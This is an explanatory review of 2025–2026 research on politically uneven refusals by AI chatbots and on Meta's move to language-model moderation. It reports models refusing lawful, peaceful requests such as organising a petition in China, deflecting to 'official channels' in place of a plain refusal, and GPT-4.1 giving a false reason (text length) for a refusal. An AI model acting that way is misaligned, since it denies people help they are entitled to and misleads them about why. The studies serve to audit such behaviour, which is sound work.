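*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested four models from US developers (GPT-4o, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash), four from Chinese developers (Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K2.6) and two small open-weight models, which anyone can download. It counted blocks by a provider's filter as refusals, so its results describe the whole service rather than the model alone.

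The first test compared the two countries' models on 58 requests for help with things like rigging elections or censoring the press, and on 58 non-political requests of similar severity. The gap between Chinese and US models was 18.4 percentage points larger on the political requests. However, about a quarter of the 70 ways to split the eight models into two groups of four would produce a difference at least that large, and without GPT-4o and Gemini the difference falls to −0.9 points. The comparison therefore doesn't establish that Chinese models are especially strict about politics in general.

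The stronger evidence comes from 216 requests in which an ordinary citizen wants help with something lawful and peaceful. Each of 18 policy topics is the subject of 12 requests, which vary by whether the citizen supports or opposes the government, whether they want to organise other people or to research and write alone, and whether they live in China, a foreign democracy or an invented place. Only the city names and the words for the government change between countries. The table shows the percentage of English requests that each group of models refused.

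| Models | China | Foreign democracy | Invented place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four from Chinese developers | 86.1 | 24.0 | 28.5 |
| Four from US developers | 22.9 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| Two small open-weight models | 36.8 | 22.2 | 22.2 |

Kimi, for example, gave a detailed plan for a petition in a Canadian city. When the researchers substituted Chinese cities, it declined and referred the user to official channels. The results for the invented places show that the Chinese models were not simply reacting to any place name.

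Whether the citizen wanted to organise others also mattered, and it mattered more than the opinion. These are the Chinese models' refusal rates, averaged over the three kinds of place:

| | Research or write alone | Organise others |
|---|---|---|
| Supports the government | 23.6% | 53.7% |
| Opposes the government | 41.7% | 65.7% |

Refusals rose by 27 points on average when a request involved organising people, and by 15 when it opposed the government. The models also refused more than half of the requests to mobilise people in support of the government. Organising raised refusals by only 8 points for non-political events, such as a charity book drive, so organising alone explains little of the increase for political requests.

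Research on Chinese social media found a similar pattern, with censors suppressing posts that could help people act together more than posts that criticised the government. But the models are less selective, and refused 42% of requests that criticised the government without organising anyone. When asked to classify the same requests, three of the four Chinese models still correctly labelled such criticism as non-mobilising 95% of the time. The fourth, Doubao, refused to classify many of the requests about organising in China.

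The US models showed a milder version of both effects. Their regression results imply that organising raised refusals by about 7 points for the government's supporters and 22 for its opponents. Nearly all of this came from requests set in China, where the models refused roughly 45% of organising requests. The swap is a fair test only if both versions deserve the same answer, but organising a protest in Beijing may expose the user to dangers that the same protest in Toronto would not. The experiment can't show whether a refusal reflects concern for the user or deference to the government.

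### Refusing without saying no

Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment in Chinese with the Chinese models. The effect of organising was almost the same, at 29 points, but the gap between China and foreign countries shrank from 62 points to about 20.

In Chinese, much of the resistance took the form of deflection instead of explicit refusal. Deflections, such as referring the user to official channels or heavily qualifying the help, made up 23% of answers to political requests, compared with 2% in English. Counting them as failures to help widened the gap between countries in Chinese again, though it stayed smaller than in English. An audit that counted only explicit refusals would make the Chinese-language service look more helpful than it was.

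The problem also occurs outside China. *Understanding Content Moderation in Large Language Models through Restricted Books* (2026) found that models moderated questions about books challenged in American libraries, mainly through warnings and hedging. The amount of moderation varied with the type of book and depended heavily on how the researchers framed the question.

Two AI reviewers coded the chatbots' answers in Liu and colleagues' study, and their coding closely matched that of human coders on a sample of 480 (a kappa of 0.94). The coding of the Chinese-language answers is still preliminary.

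### Nationality outside domestic politics

*PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 models, half from US developers and half from Chinese ones, and found much smaller differences. The test requests were for help with gaining power, taking it from someone or reducing someone else's, in settings from offices to governments. The researchers then swapped the nationalities of the user and the person or group who would lose out.

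Swapping the American and Chinese sides, which include each country's allies, changed average refusal rates by at most 1.7 percentage points. The small differences did not favour the developer's own country. When a user wanted to weaken someone without gaining anything, the odds of refusal were 17% lower if the target was on the American side, and the difference was in the same direction for Chinese and US models.

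These results are compatible with those of Liu and colleagues because PowerBench varies the nationality of the people involved, while Liu and colleagues vary which government a political campaign concerns. A model can often refuse requests about protests in Shanghai and still treat requests about a Chinese and an American office rival almost identically.

PowerBench also tested models in eight languages. Individual models refused more in some languages than in others, but which languages these were varied by model, so refusal rates averaged across models differed by at most 5 points between languages. An auditor who tested only one model could easily assume that its pattern applied to others.

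### One bombing, two countries

A chatbot can answer both versions of a question and still treat the two countries differently. *Poli-Bias* (Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues, 2026) tests for this with invented violations of international law. In one scenario, set in 2028, Russia's armed forces bomb an apartment building to kill one suspected militant, and 106 Ukrainian civilians die. The other version swaps the two countries' roles.

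The team used 61 scenarios and 32 pairs of countries. Half the pairs are in conflict or political tension. The other half are controls, either countries without recent conflicts, such as France and Germany, or fictional countries. Each prompt asks the model to classify the act legally, rate its severity, defend the aggressor, or argue for the target.

An AI judge, Claude Opus 4.5, then compared the two answers. It scored their differences from 0 to 3 on each of five criteria, for a maximum of 15: loaded language, how serious the harm sounds, depth of argument, legal standards and who gets the blame. One-sided refusals also count, as do answers that reject the scenario for only one country, for example by saying the events never happened.

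| Model | Pairs in conflict or tension | Control pairs | Difference | Scenario rejected for one country only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 2.95 | 2.45 | 0.50 | 0.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 2.87 | 2.23 | 0.64 | 1.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 4.53 | 3.75 | 0.78 | 1.5% |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 3.78 | 2.90 | 0.88 | 0.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 4.95 | 3.63 | 1.32 | 2.8% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 4.16 | 2.43 | 1.73 | 14.2% |
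| Qwen3.5-122B | 4.96 | 2.85 | 2.11 | 22.3% |

All seven models were less consistent about pairs of countries in conflict or tension than about control pairs, and none of the differences is likely to be due to chance. But most of each score is noise. When the researchers reworded the opening line and kept the countries the same, the answers still differed by 2.54 points on average. Swapping the countries added 1.24 points for pairs in conflict or tension and 0.57 for controls.

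The models' scores also have different causes. GPT-OSS-120B has the lowest score in the first column partly because it often refused both versions, which is even-handed but unhelpful. For Qwen3.5-122B, leaving out every pair with a rejected scenario cuts the score from 4.96 to 3.27. Some rejections may reflect real-world knowledge that makes one version more plausible than its reverse. Telling the model to assume the stated facts were accurate lowered its score by about a point. Both Qwen models, made by the Chinese company Alibaba, were particularly inconsistent in scenarios involving China.

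In a small check of Claude's scores, two master's students scored 50 pairs of answers without seeing Claude's verdicts. They agreed well with each other (a weighted kappa of 0.75) but less well with Claude (0.50). Half of the pairs were those on which Claude and a second AI judge disagreed most. On the other half, which was chosen at random, Claude's agreement with the students was 0.69, close to the students' 0.81 with each other. Hiding the countries' names from Claude barely changed its scores. The average scores are therefore fairly trustworthy, but the score for any single pair is not.

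It is less certain which country the models favoured. Across the seven models, the answers leaned towards Ukraine over Russia and towards Israel over Iran. For Israel and Palestine, 102 pairs favoured Israel, 75 favoured Palestine and 82 favoured neither, but rewording the question to the judge reversed the result. Poli-Bias therefore provides good evidence that models treat that conflict inconsistently, but doesn't reliably show which side benefits.

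### How quickly results go out of date

Most audits test a model once, but in the summer of 2025 Dai and colleagues began repeating theirs about every two weeks. They asked GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek to repeat 3,121 Wikipedia articles on 421 social issues, and ran the same articles through OpenAI's moderation endpoint. A refusal to repeat an encyclopedia article is hard to justify, so the method needs no labels. It provides little evidence about how chatbots treat insults or campaign material.

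Overall refusal rates ranged from 1.2% for GPT-5 to 3.9% for GPT-4.1. On topics sensitive in China, DeepSeek refused about 31% of the time and GPT-5 refused 0.4% of the time.

Some refusal rates changed within weeks. Between 18 August and 1 September 2025, GPT-4.1's refusals on a topic about Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60%, while GPT-5 and the moderation endpoint showed no such increase. In early September, GPT-5's refusals on abortion rose from zero to 20%, and GPT-4.1's then reached 30%. OpenAI announced no change on abortion. Texas legislators passed a bill that week allowing lawsuits against people who supply abortion pills, but any connection is speculative.

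These percentages represent few refusals. Each topic had about ten articles, so the Israel result probably reflects about four additional refusals, and GPT-5's abortion result reflects two. GPT-4.1 was also inconsistent, repeating 173 of the articles (5.5%) in some rounds and refusing them in others. It refused fewer than that in a typical round.

To check the abortion finding, the researchers ran GPT-4.1 again. It refused "History of abortion" in all 100 runs and "Anti-abortion movements" in 75, but never refused an unrelated article on skilled workers. The regular rounds had recorded no refusals for "Anti-abortion movements". An article with a 75% chance of refusal would rarely go several rounds without one, so the model probably did change. The researchers report no such reruns for Israel, and that finding is weaker.

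GPT-4.1's stated reasons do little to clarify why it refused. About 70% of its refusals cited the text's length. It gave that reason for an article on the persecution of Uyghurs, yet it repeated longer articles more than 380 times.

Results may also depend on how a tester reaches the model. Researchers usually use an API, which lets software send requests directly, while most people use a website or app. In *Dual Standards*, Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues (2026) put 100 sensitive statements to ChatGPT and Gemini by both routes in October 2025 and concluded that the websites moderate more strictly. The table shows how many of the 100 pairs of responses each judge considered more moderated by one route than the other.

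| Judge | Gemini: website / API | ChatGPT: website / API |
|---|---|---|
| Two human annotators | 6 / 4 | 3 / 1 |
| GPT-4o | 18 / 9 | 18 / 13 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42 / 6 | 78 / 5 |

The study doesn't reliably show that the chatbots' websites were stricter than their APIs. All the judges rated the websites as stricter, but the differences in the human and GPT-4o ratings are small enough to be due to chance, especially as the researchers collected only one answer per statement through each route. Only Claude's ratings showed a large gap, and for ChatGPT they agreed with the human ratings in just 14% of cases. The team's own classifier pointed to the API as stricter for Gemini, marking 89% of its API answers as moderated and 78% of its website answers. The two routes did clearly give different answers, with ChatGPT's being twice as long on the website.

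An audit's percentages therefore describe one version of a model, accessed in one way, during one period. Comparisons made at the same time should stay accurate longer, because an update that makes a model stricter about everything affects both sides. Several audits since early 2025, using different questions and model versions, have found that DeepSeek tends to avoid discussing Chinese politics, so this is unlikely to be temporary. A two-week jump in one model's refusals about Israel deserves much less confidence until somebody repeats the test.

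### Law, company policy, training data or developers' views?

Chinese law is the most obvious explanation for Chinese models' refusals about China. Rules in force since August 2023 forbid AI services from producing content that incites subversion or undermines national unity. Services with "the capacity for social mobilization" must pass a security assessment, and that phrase closely matches what Liu and colleagues found the models refusing. CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* reports that 611 services and 306 apps had completed the mandatory registration by November 2025. The regulator has reported that companies improved their blocking of politically sensitive content during a 2025 campaign, so official pressure changed some products.

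In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) tried to separate the effect of law on refusals from other causes. They asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, usually 100 times each. When asked in Chinese, the four Chinese models refused 10% to 60% of the time, while the five others refused at most 2.8%. The language of the questions made far less difference than the developer's country, whereas switching to English should have removed much of the gap if Chinese-language training text were the main cause. The gap mostly closed on 30 less sensitive topics, which counts against explanations such as weaker technology or generally cautious companies.

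This makes censorship by regulation more plausible, but gaps in the training data could also explain the pattern. Chinese websites have long removed material on the most sensitive topics, so a model trained on what remained could do badly on questions about those topics and well on others. One Chinese model described the Nobel Peace Prize laureate Liu Xiaobo as a Japanese scientist, which could be evasion or ignorance. Pan and Xu also point to ChatGLM, which came out before the rules took effect and had the lowest refusal rate of the Chinese models, but they note that its academic origins might explain the low rate.

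The petition experiment better rules out ignorance as an explanation. Kimi explained how to organise a petition in Canada, so its refusal to help with one in China evidently wasn't due to missing facts. Training text could still have led it to associate Chinese protests with danger or illegality. Something similar may explain the US models' refusals, since Chinese law doesn't bind their developers in the same way. Training text can affect American models' answers too. Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate*, reports research in which GPT-4o and Claude Opus gave answers closer to the Chinese government's position when the questions were in Chinese rather than English.

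OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 faced the same laws in the same weeks, but only GPT-4.1 became stricter about Israel. If that change was real, it came from something OpenAI did to the model rather than from the law, whether or not anyone meant to affect answers about Israel. Law and company policy are harder to separate in China because the state leaves enforcement to companies. A company that worries more about being punished for leniency than about complaints that it refuses too much may refuse more than the law requires, which could explain why the Chinese models refused so much ordinary criticism.

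Liu and colleagues warn that their design cannot establish why refusals differ by country. A model's country of origin is linked to its regulation, training data, technical design and company decisions, and none of these were randomly assigned. Their experiment shows that naming China changes the answer, but not which stage of development produced the change or whether regulation caused it.

The evidence on developers' personal views is the weakest, because none of these studies measured them. Chinese and US models leaned in the same direction in PowerBench, which is evidence against simple national loyalty. The refusal audits provide little evidence about the American left and right. Dai and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 refused more articles connected with Joe Biden than with Donald Trump or Kamala Harris, but they did not match the articles, which differed in length and content.

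## Can better models, rules or outside oversight reduce the asymmetry?

Some of the errors described so far occurred because models misinterpreted the text, such as when they classified a misspelling of "likes" as a slur. More capable models should make fewer of these errors. Other errors came from the rule, the labels or the threshold, and a model can repeat those even if it interprets every word correctly.

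### Meta's switch to language models

In March 2026, Meta announced that it would use advanced AI systems for more enforcement and rely less on outside contractors (Meta, 2026). By June, language models were deciding about half of all review requests, which people used to decide, according to *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It’s automating more anyway* (Wallace, 2026). Meta was aiming for at least 90% in some categories by the end of the year.

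Meta says that in tests it has not published, the models made 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers and found 10% more violations. The March announcement gave separate results for scams, impersonation, hacked accounts and sexual solicitation, where one system caught twice as many violations as review teams and made over 60% fewer mistakes. None of those results concerned hate speech, praise of terrorism or political insults. Meta also said the new systems work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, up from about 80 languages, but gave no error rates for any of them.

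A lower average can hide a worse result for one side. The average error rate is

$$\bar{e} = \sum_g w_g e_g,$$

where w is each group's share of permitted posts and e is its false positive rate. Suppose Greens write 5% of permitted posts, and human reviewers wrongly remove 1% of each party's. A new model wrongly removes 2% of the Greens' posts and 0.81% of the Blues'. The average falls to 0.87%, which is 13% lower, while Greens lose twice as many harmless posts as before. Speakers of a less common language could easily be in the Greens' position.

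Meta trains its models on past decisions by human reviewers, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, so the models may repeat mistakes that most reviewers share. They can still be more accurate than individual reviewers, because careless mistakes tend to cancel out over many examples. If reviewers carelessly misjudge 5% of each party's posts and also misread a Green idiom in another 2% of Green posts, their error rate is 7% for Greens and 5% for other parties. A model that repeats only the misreading is far more accurate for every party, with error rates of 2% and zero, but all its errors affect Greens.

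Meta's employees told the *Guardian* in November 2026 that the systems struggled with nuance, especially outside English, and removed posts they should have left up. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) quotes one employee who called the situation "really a mess" and describes understaffed teams that could no longer correct mistakes easily. The employees gave no error rates, and staff who saw colleagues lose their jobs may judge the replacement harshly. But their account is compatible with Meta's figures, since errors could rise in some languages while the average falls.

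Counts of suspended accounts are harder to interpret. Repro Uncensored, a group that tracks online censorship, recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026, according to bdnews24.com's *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026). The monthly rate rose about sixfold. However, the group follows movements concerned with gender, health and justice, and its 2025 figure includes severe restrictions as well as removals, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. It recorded 81 incidents in 2024, so the increase began well before March 2026. The totals don't separate mistaken removals from justified ones, or language models' decisions from those of people and older software. They also include no comparison with groups on the other side, such as opponents of abortion.

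Some mistakes with political effects don't depend on how well a model classifies posts, so a better hate speech classifier would not prevent them. On 17 October 2026, Instagram suspended the account of No Kings, a protest movement against President Trump, for about 90 minutes at the height of a national day of action. Meta first blamed unusually frequent activity. The next day it said its security systems had detected an AI tool reading profiles and posts in intense bursts and had wrongly taken the account down.

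### Dialect routing and separate thresholds

Since November 2024, Meta has used software to detect the dialect of an Arabic post and route the post to a moderator likely to understand it. This addresses one of the likely causes of error that BSR identified.

Meta wrote in 2025 that it expected dialect routing to reduce errors, but it published no before-and-after measurements. The software may also misidentify short posts or posts that mix dialects, and Meta needs enough reviewers for each dialect when a crisis begins. The main limit now is that routing helps only posts that a person reviews. As language models take over reviews, the benefit will depend increasingly on whether Meta retrains them on the better decisions made since routing began or on older ones.

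Separate thresholds for each language correct for scores that run too high or too low, as the earlier example of three languages showed, but setting them requires labelled posts. Telling a 1% false positive rate from 1.5% takes roughly 7,700 permitted posts per language, so a platform covering 100 languages would need about 770,000 labels. It would have to repeat at least some of that labelling whenever it retrained the model.

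Adjusting thresholds also can't correct for words a model hasn't learned. Hartmann and colleagues cite a test in which Perspective scored an abusive Hindi word at 0.10 and the same insult in English at 0.97. A threshold low enough to catch the Hindi word would probably flag many harmless Hindi comments. Fixing this requires more Hindi training data, which costs more than adjusting a threshold.

Regional thresholds can also widen the asymmetry. Meta chose its 25% threshold for comments from the Palestinian territories to reduce visible abuse, not to equalise false positive rates.

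### Keeping disagreement, and reading the rule

Hartmann and colleagues want a classifier's score to reflect how far people agree about a text. For political posts, a single agreement score doesn't show whether people disagree along party lines. If 80% of Greens and 20% of Blues consider a post hateful, a panel with equal numbers of each gives it 50%, the same score as a post that half of each party considers hateful. Predicting each party's answer separately distinguishes the two cases, and a platform could then delete a post automatically only when both predictions are high. X's Community Notes similarly requires agreement among users who usually disagree.

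There is little evidence that modelling each annotator separately works as a moderation method. In the HateXplain experiment, it did not improve accuracy on disputed posts, though it made the model less confident when it was wrong. The method also has a political drawback, because abuse that only its targets recognise would stay up until a person reviewed it. A company would also need to record its annotators' politics or religion, which is sensitive information.

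A classifier that reads a written policy could have applied Meta's narrower rule on *shaheed* as soon as the company adopted it in 2024. Auditors could also run the same posts through such a model under the old and new rules. Any consistent change in a verdict would be due to the wording, which would help auditors tell whether an asymmetry comes from the rule or the model.

Such models don't always follow the instructions in their prompts. Wang and Song found that adding a definition of hate speech left most of Hy4's gap for women in place and widened its gap for immigrants. Hartmann and colleagues point out that policy prompts also let whoever writes the prompt choose the definition, and that developers record changes to prompts no more carefully than changes to models. An operator could change a rule just before an election without any public record.

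### Training a model to treat paired topics alike

In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) tried to train political asymmetry out of a chatbot. They gave models matched requests on pairs such as socialism and capitalism, Obama and Reagan, or gun control and gun rights. In one example, GPT-5.5 criticised Christianity under ten headings but began its answer about Islam by declining to make a "blanket attack".

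The researchers used an AI judge to measure sentiment consistency and helpfulness consistency. For sentiment consistency, the judge compares the two answers in a pair, using a list of 38 techniques such as selective caveats and uneven scepticism. For helpfulness consistency, it scores each answer separately on how fully it does what the user asked. A model can do well on sentiment consistency by hedging about everything, and on helpfulness consistency by writing one-sided propaganda for whoever asks.

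They then trained Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model, using about 500 prompts for each goal. On the sentiment prompts, the reward was

$$r = r_{\text{bias}} \times r_{\text{help}}.$$

The reward is the product of two terms. The first is highest when an answer falls midway between a left-leaning and a right-leaning example on the same topic, and the second rises with helpfulness. A useless answer therefore gets no reward, however balanced it is. If the terms were added instead, the model could get part of the reward by refusing to answer.

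| Model | Sentiment consistency | Helpfulness consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B before training | 20.9% | 51.6% |
| Qwen3-14B after training | 61.5% | 95.1% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 47.4% | 87.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.5% | 72.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 76.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 33.2% | 78.8% |

After inexpensive training, a small model was more even-handed than much larger ones, so capability alone evidently doesn't produce even-handedness. The improvement also extended beyond the training topics. In a separate test of how the model weighs lives against each other, it assigned a lower value to every non-white group than to white people before training, but much more equal values afterward.

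The second column is less informative than its name suggests, because it averages the helpfulness of all the answers without comparing the two sides. GPT-5.5's 76.3% could mean equal help for both sides, or full help for one and about 53% for the other. The trained model's 95.1% allows a gap of at most about ten points. The first column compares the two answers, but the training reward used the same list of techniques as the test, which probably makes the trained model look better than it is. Using different AI judges for training (Gemini 3.1 Pro) and testing (GPT-5.5) reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

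The choice of pairs and examples is also political. Phan and colleagues treat Islam as a left-coded topic and Christianity as a right-coded one, which fits some American arguments but makes little sense in Egypt. The midpoint depends on the left-leaning and right-leaning examples, which Gemini wrote. If the left-leaning example is mild and the right-leaning one is extreme, the "balanced" answer lies to the right of where many people would put it.

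The method trained a chatbot to write differently, rather than a classifier to label posts differently. A version for moderation might reward a model for judging equivalent insults to Greens and Blues the same way. People would still have to decide which insults are equivalent.

### Three standards of neutrality

People who argue about these remedies often want different kinds of neutrality. One kind is applying the same rules to everyone. Meta appeals to this standard when it says that "everyone on our platforms is subject to the same set of rules". The researchers who studied Twitter's suspensions also relied on it when they argued that a neutral rule can punish one side more.

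Another standard is equal error rates, which means a classifier should be equally likely to leave up a harmless post regardless of who wrote it and to remove a threat regardless of whom it targets. Auditors such as Proebsting and colleagues measure false positives with this standard in mind.

A third requires equal outcomes, such as the same share of posts removed or the same reach. People use it, often without saying so, when they cite a gap in suspensions as proof of bias. BSR's concept of unintentional bias is similar, because it covers neutral-looking policies that affect groups differently. Few people defend equal removal rates as a general rule, but equal outcomes have more appeal during an election, when voters may expect a platform to give two candidates' official accounts similar access to the public.

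Suppose a model scores the Greens' language 0.20 too high, and 8% of Green posts break the rule compared with 2% of Blue ones. The Blues' threshold stays at 0.70, which gives them a false positive rate of 1%, a false negative rate of 20% and a removal rate of 2.6%. The table shows how different thresholds would affect the Greens.

| Threshold for Greens | False positive rate | False negative rate | Posts removed |
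|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70, the same as for Blues | 4% | 8% | 11.0% |
| 0.90, to equalise error rates | 1% | 20% | 7.3% |
| Higher still, to equalise removals | Under 1% | At least 68% | 2.6% |

Someone who wants equal error rates would choose the second row, and someone who wants equal outcomes would choose the third. Someone who wants equal rules could choose the first or second, depending on whether "the same rule" means the same numerical threshold or the same written policy. Meta must mean the written policy, since it has used different thresholds in different places. Because prevalence differs between the parties, no threshold will satisfy all three standards.

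Equal error rates are the best test of a classifier, because they make people's treatment depend on their own posts rather than on how their political allies behave. But they don't test whether the rule itself is fair, so a classifier could pass while enforcing a ban on praising only the Greens' militia. The same-rule standard also has this weakness.

### A court and an oversight board

A court acted quickly during Brazil's 2026 presidential election. On 10 October, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva's campaign accused Meta of favouring his opponent, Flávio Bolsonaro. Its examples included an automatic translation that changed "future prisoner" to "future president" in a comment about Bolsonaro. The newspaper *Folha de S. Paulo* reported that staff had acknowledged in internal messages that Meta restricted Lula's accounts more than Bolsonaro's.

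Five days later, the electoral court ordered Meta to treat the candidates equally or pay 500,000 reais (about $98,000) a day. Wallace reports that the company listed 17 measures, including human review within two hours of any automatic restriction on the campaigns' advertising accounts. Meta denied treating the candidates unequally and blamed technical errors. Bolsonaro's campaign later complained of unfair treatment too.

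Meta gave the court promises much sooner than it gave an explanation. Prosecutors said that Meta's compliance was incomplete, partly because it had not properly explained, as the court required, how its AI tool handled posts about Lula and Bolsonaro. They also argued that the errors varied by candidate, which they thought undermined the company's explanation. This variation doesn't necessarily undermine it, because a technical fault can affect two accounts differently if they post different things, but it is a good reason to demand the records. Lula won on 25 October, and by 3 November the court had not decided whether to fine Meta.

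The Oversight Board works more slowly and has less power. It can order Meta to restore or remove particular posts, but the company can reject its wider recommendations. By the end of 2025, Meta had responded to 326 of these and committed to implementing 80% or exploring whether it could, but that figure is a poor guide to how many changes users will see. Combs (2026) reported in *Oversight board blasts Meta for removing content linked to 'No Kings' movement* that the Board did criticise Meta over No Kings and Brazil within days.

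Meta's Oversight Board has also begun to look beyond single posts and beyond Meta. In July 2026, it reported that popular models from several companies refused requests for political criticism of repressive governments more than twice as often as similar requests about more democratic ones. The Board called this "censorship by proxy" and urged companies to be more transparent, according to MLex's *AI systems reinforce political censorship, Meta’s Oversight Board says* (2026).

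On 1 October the Oversight Board announced research into how platforms can use language models for moderation while protecting free expression and reducing harm. Its *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026) is meant to lead to guidance for the whole industry. The Board was still taking evidence that month.

CyberWell's submission (2026) is mainly concerned with hatred that models miss, such as a video of Hitler dancing at Auschwitz with a juice box emoji standing in for "Jews", while Meta's employees and Repro Uncensored are mainly concerned with harmless content that models remove. Making a model flag more coded language would help with the first problem but could easily worsen the second, so the Board's guidance will be contentious. The Board has binding power only over Meta and will have to persuade other companies to follow the guidance.

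### Legal access in Europe, neutrality clauses in America

Under Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act, researchers vetted by a national regulator can request internal data from platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The procedure opened in October 2025. Complaints and swap tests cannot supply this data. In principle, researchers could obtain random samples of the posts a platform removed and those it left up, then calculate error rates for each side. None of the audits of Meta described earlier had this kind of access.

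Under the law, the research must concern systemic risks in the EU, so a study of Arabic posts by people in Germany fits more easily than one of posts from Gaza or Israel. Platforms can also ask the regulator to change a request that would endanger security or trade secrets. In October 2025, the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made it too burdensome for researchers to get even public data.

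The United States has instead set a neutrality requirement for AI that the federal government buys. A July 2025 executive order directs agencies to buy only language models that follow the principles of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. In December 2025, the White House budget office told agencies to write these principles into contracts and to obtain documents from suppliers, such as descriptions of the model and its acceptable uses. The requirement does not apply to Facebook's decisions about users' posts.

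The order defines neutrality partly by example, naming diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideological dogma that models should not favour, but it names no right-wing counterpart. It allows a developer to build in a partisan judgment if users ask for it or can readily see it. The order is closest to the same-rule standard because it concerns what developers intentionally put into a model and sets no maximum gap in error rates or refusals. A supplier could therefore comply and still sell a model that wrongly flags one side more often. The documents could nevertheless help auditors if agencies published them.

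### After Perspective API

Outside audits also need measuring tools, but Google's subsidiary Jigsaw will close the most widely used one, Perspective API, on 31 December 2026. After that, nobody will be able to check an old score or repeat a study with the same model. Hartmann and colleagues have therefore published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. This preserves a baseline for comparison, but researchers can't use it to score a new post or to find out why German text received such high scores.

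The same paper sets out ten requirements for a successor, five technical and five about governance.

| Requirement | What a successor would have to do |
|---|---|
| Reproducibility | Give every model, dataset and measure a fixed version that others can cite |
| Validity | State what it measures and where that stops applying |
| Contextuality | Take account of the speaker, the target and the earlier conversation |
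| Uncertainty | Make scores show how much people agree |
| Multilinguality | Test and report performance separately for each language |
| Independence | Be open-source and separate from the systems it evaluates |
| Transparency | Let outsiders examine the model, training data and labelling instructions |
| Legitimacy | Define toxicity with affected communities and preserve their disagreements |
| Accountability | Undergo continuous independent audits and publish the results and repairs |
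| Sustainability | Have enough funders to survive the loss of any one |

Separate results for each language would reveal gaps that a single score hides, and details of who labelled the data would help researchers explain them. Versioning would be the easiest improvement, and fuller documentation would also help. Perspective's documentation did not mention that it scored only the first 501 characters of each text, so a threat at the end of a long post would have had no effect on the score.

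Using context is more difficult. A classifier given information about the speaker can distinguish a reclaimed slur from an attack, which should reduce wrongful removals. But it will also score the same sentence differently for different speakers, and a model that can infer a speaker's politics could use that too. The classifier would also need more personal data about speakers and the people they mention. Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge this privacy problem and do not claim to have solved it.

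They find that no available classifier meets the requirements for both reproducibility and validity. Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, was trained on Jigsaw's data and covers seven languages, compared with Perspective's 18. OpenAI's free moderation service uses a model name that always points to the latest version, so its behaviour can change even when the researcher changes nothing. Open guard models let auditors write their own definition, and an auditor who saves both the model and the prompt can at least repeat the test.

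A successor would also need an institution to run it. A company can hand over a research tool instead of closing it, as Meta did in 2022 when Dynabench, its platform for testing AI models, moved to the non-profit consortium MLCommons. Hartmann and colleagues ask Jigsaw to release its models and labelling guidelines, and call on three academic associations to set up a permanent working group with its own funding, but they don't estimate the cost. Most research grants last only a few years, while a classifier that tracks political slang needs new labels for as long as people keep inventing new terms.
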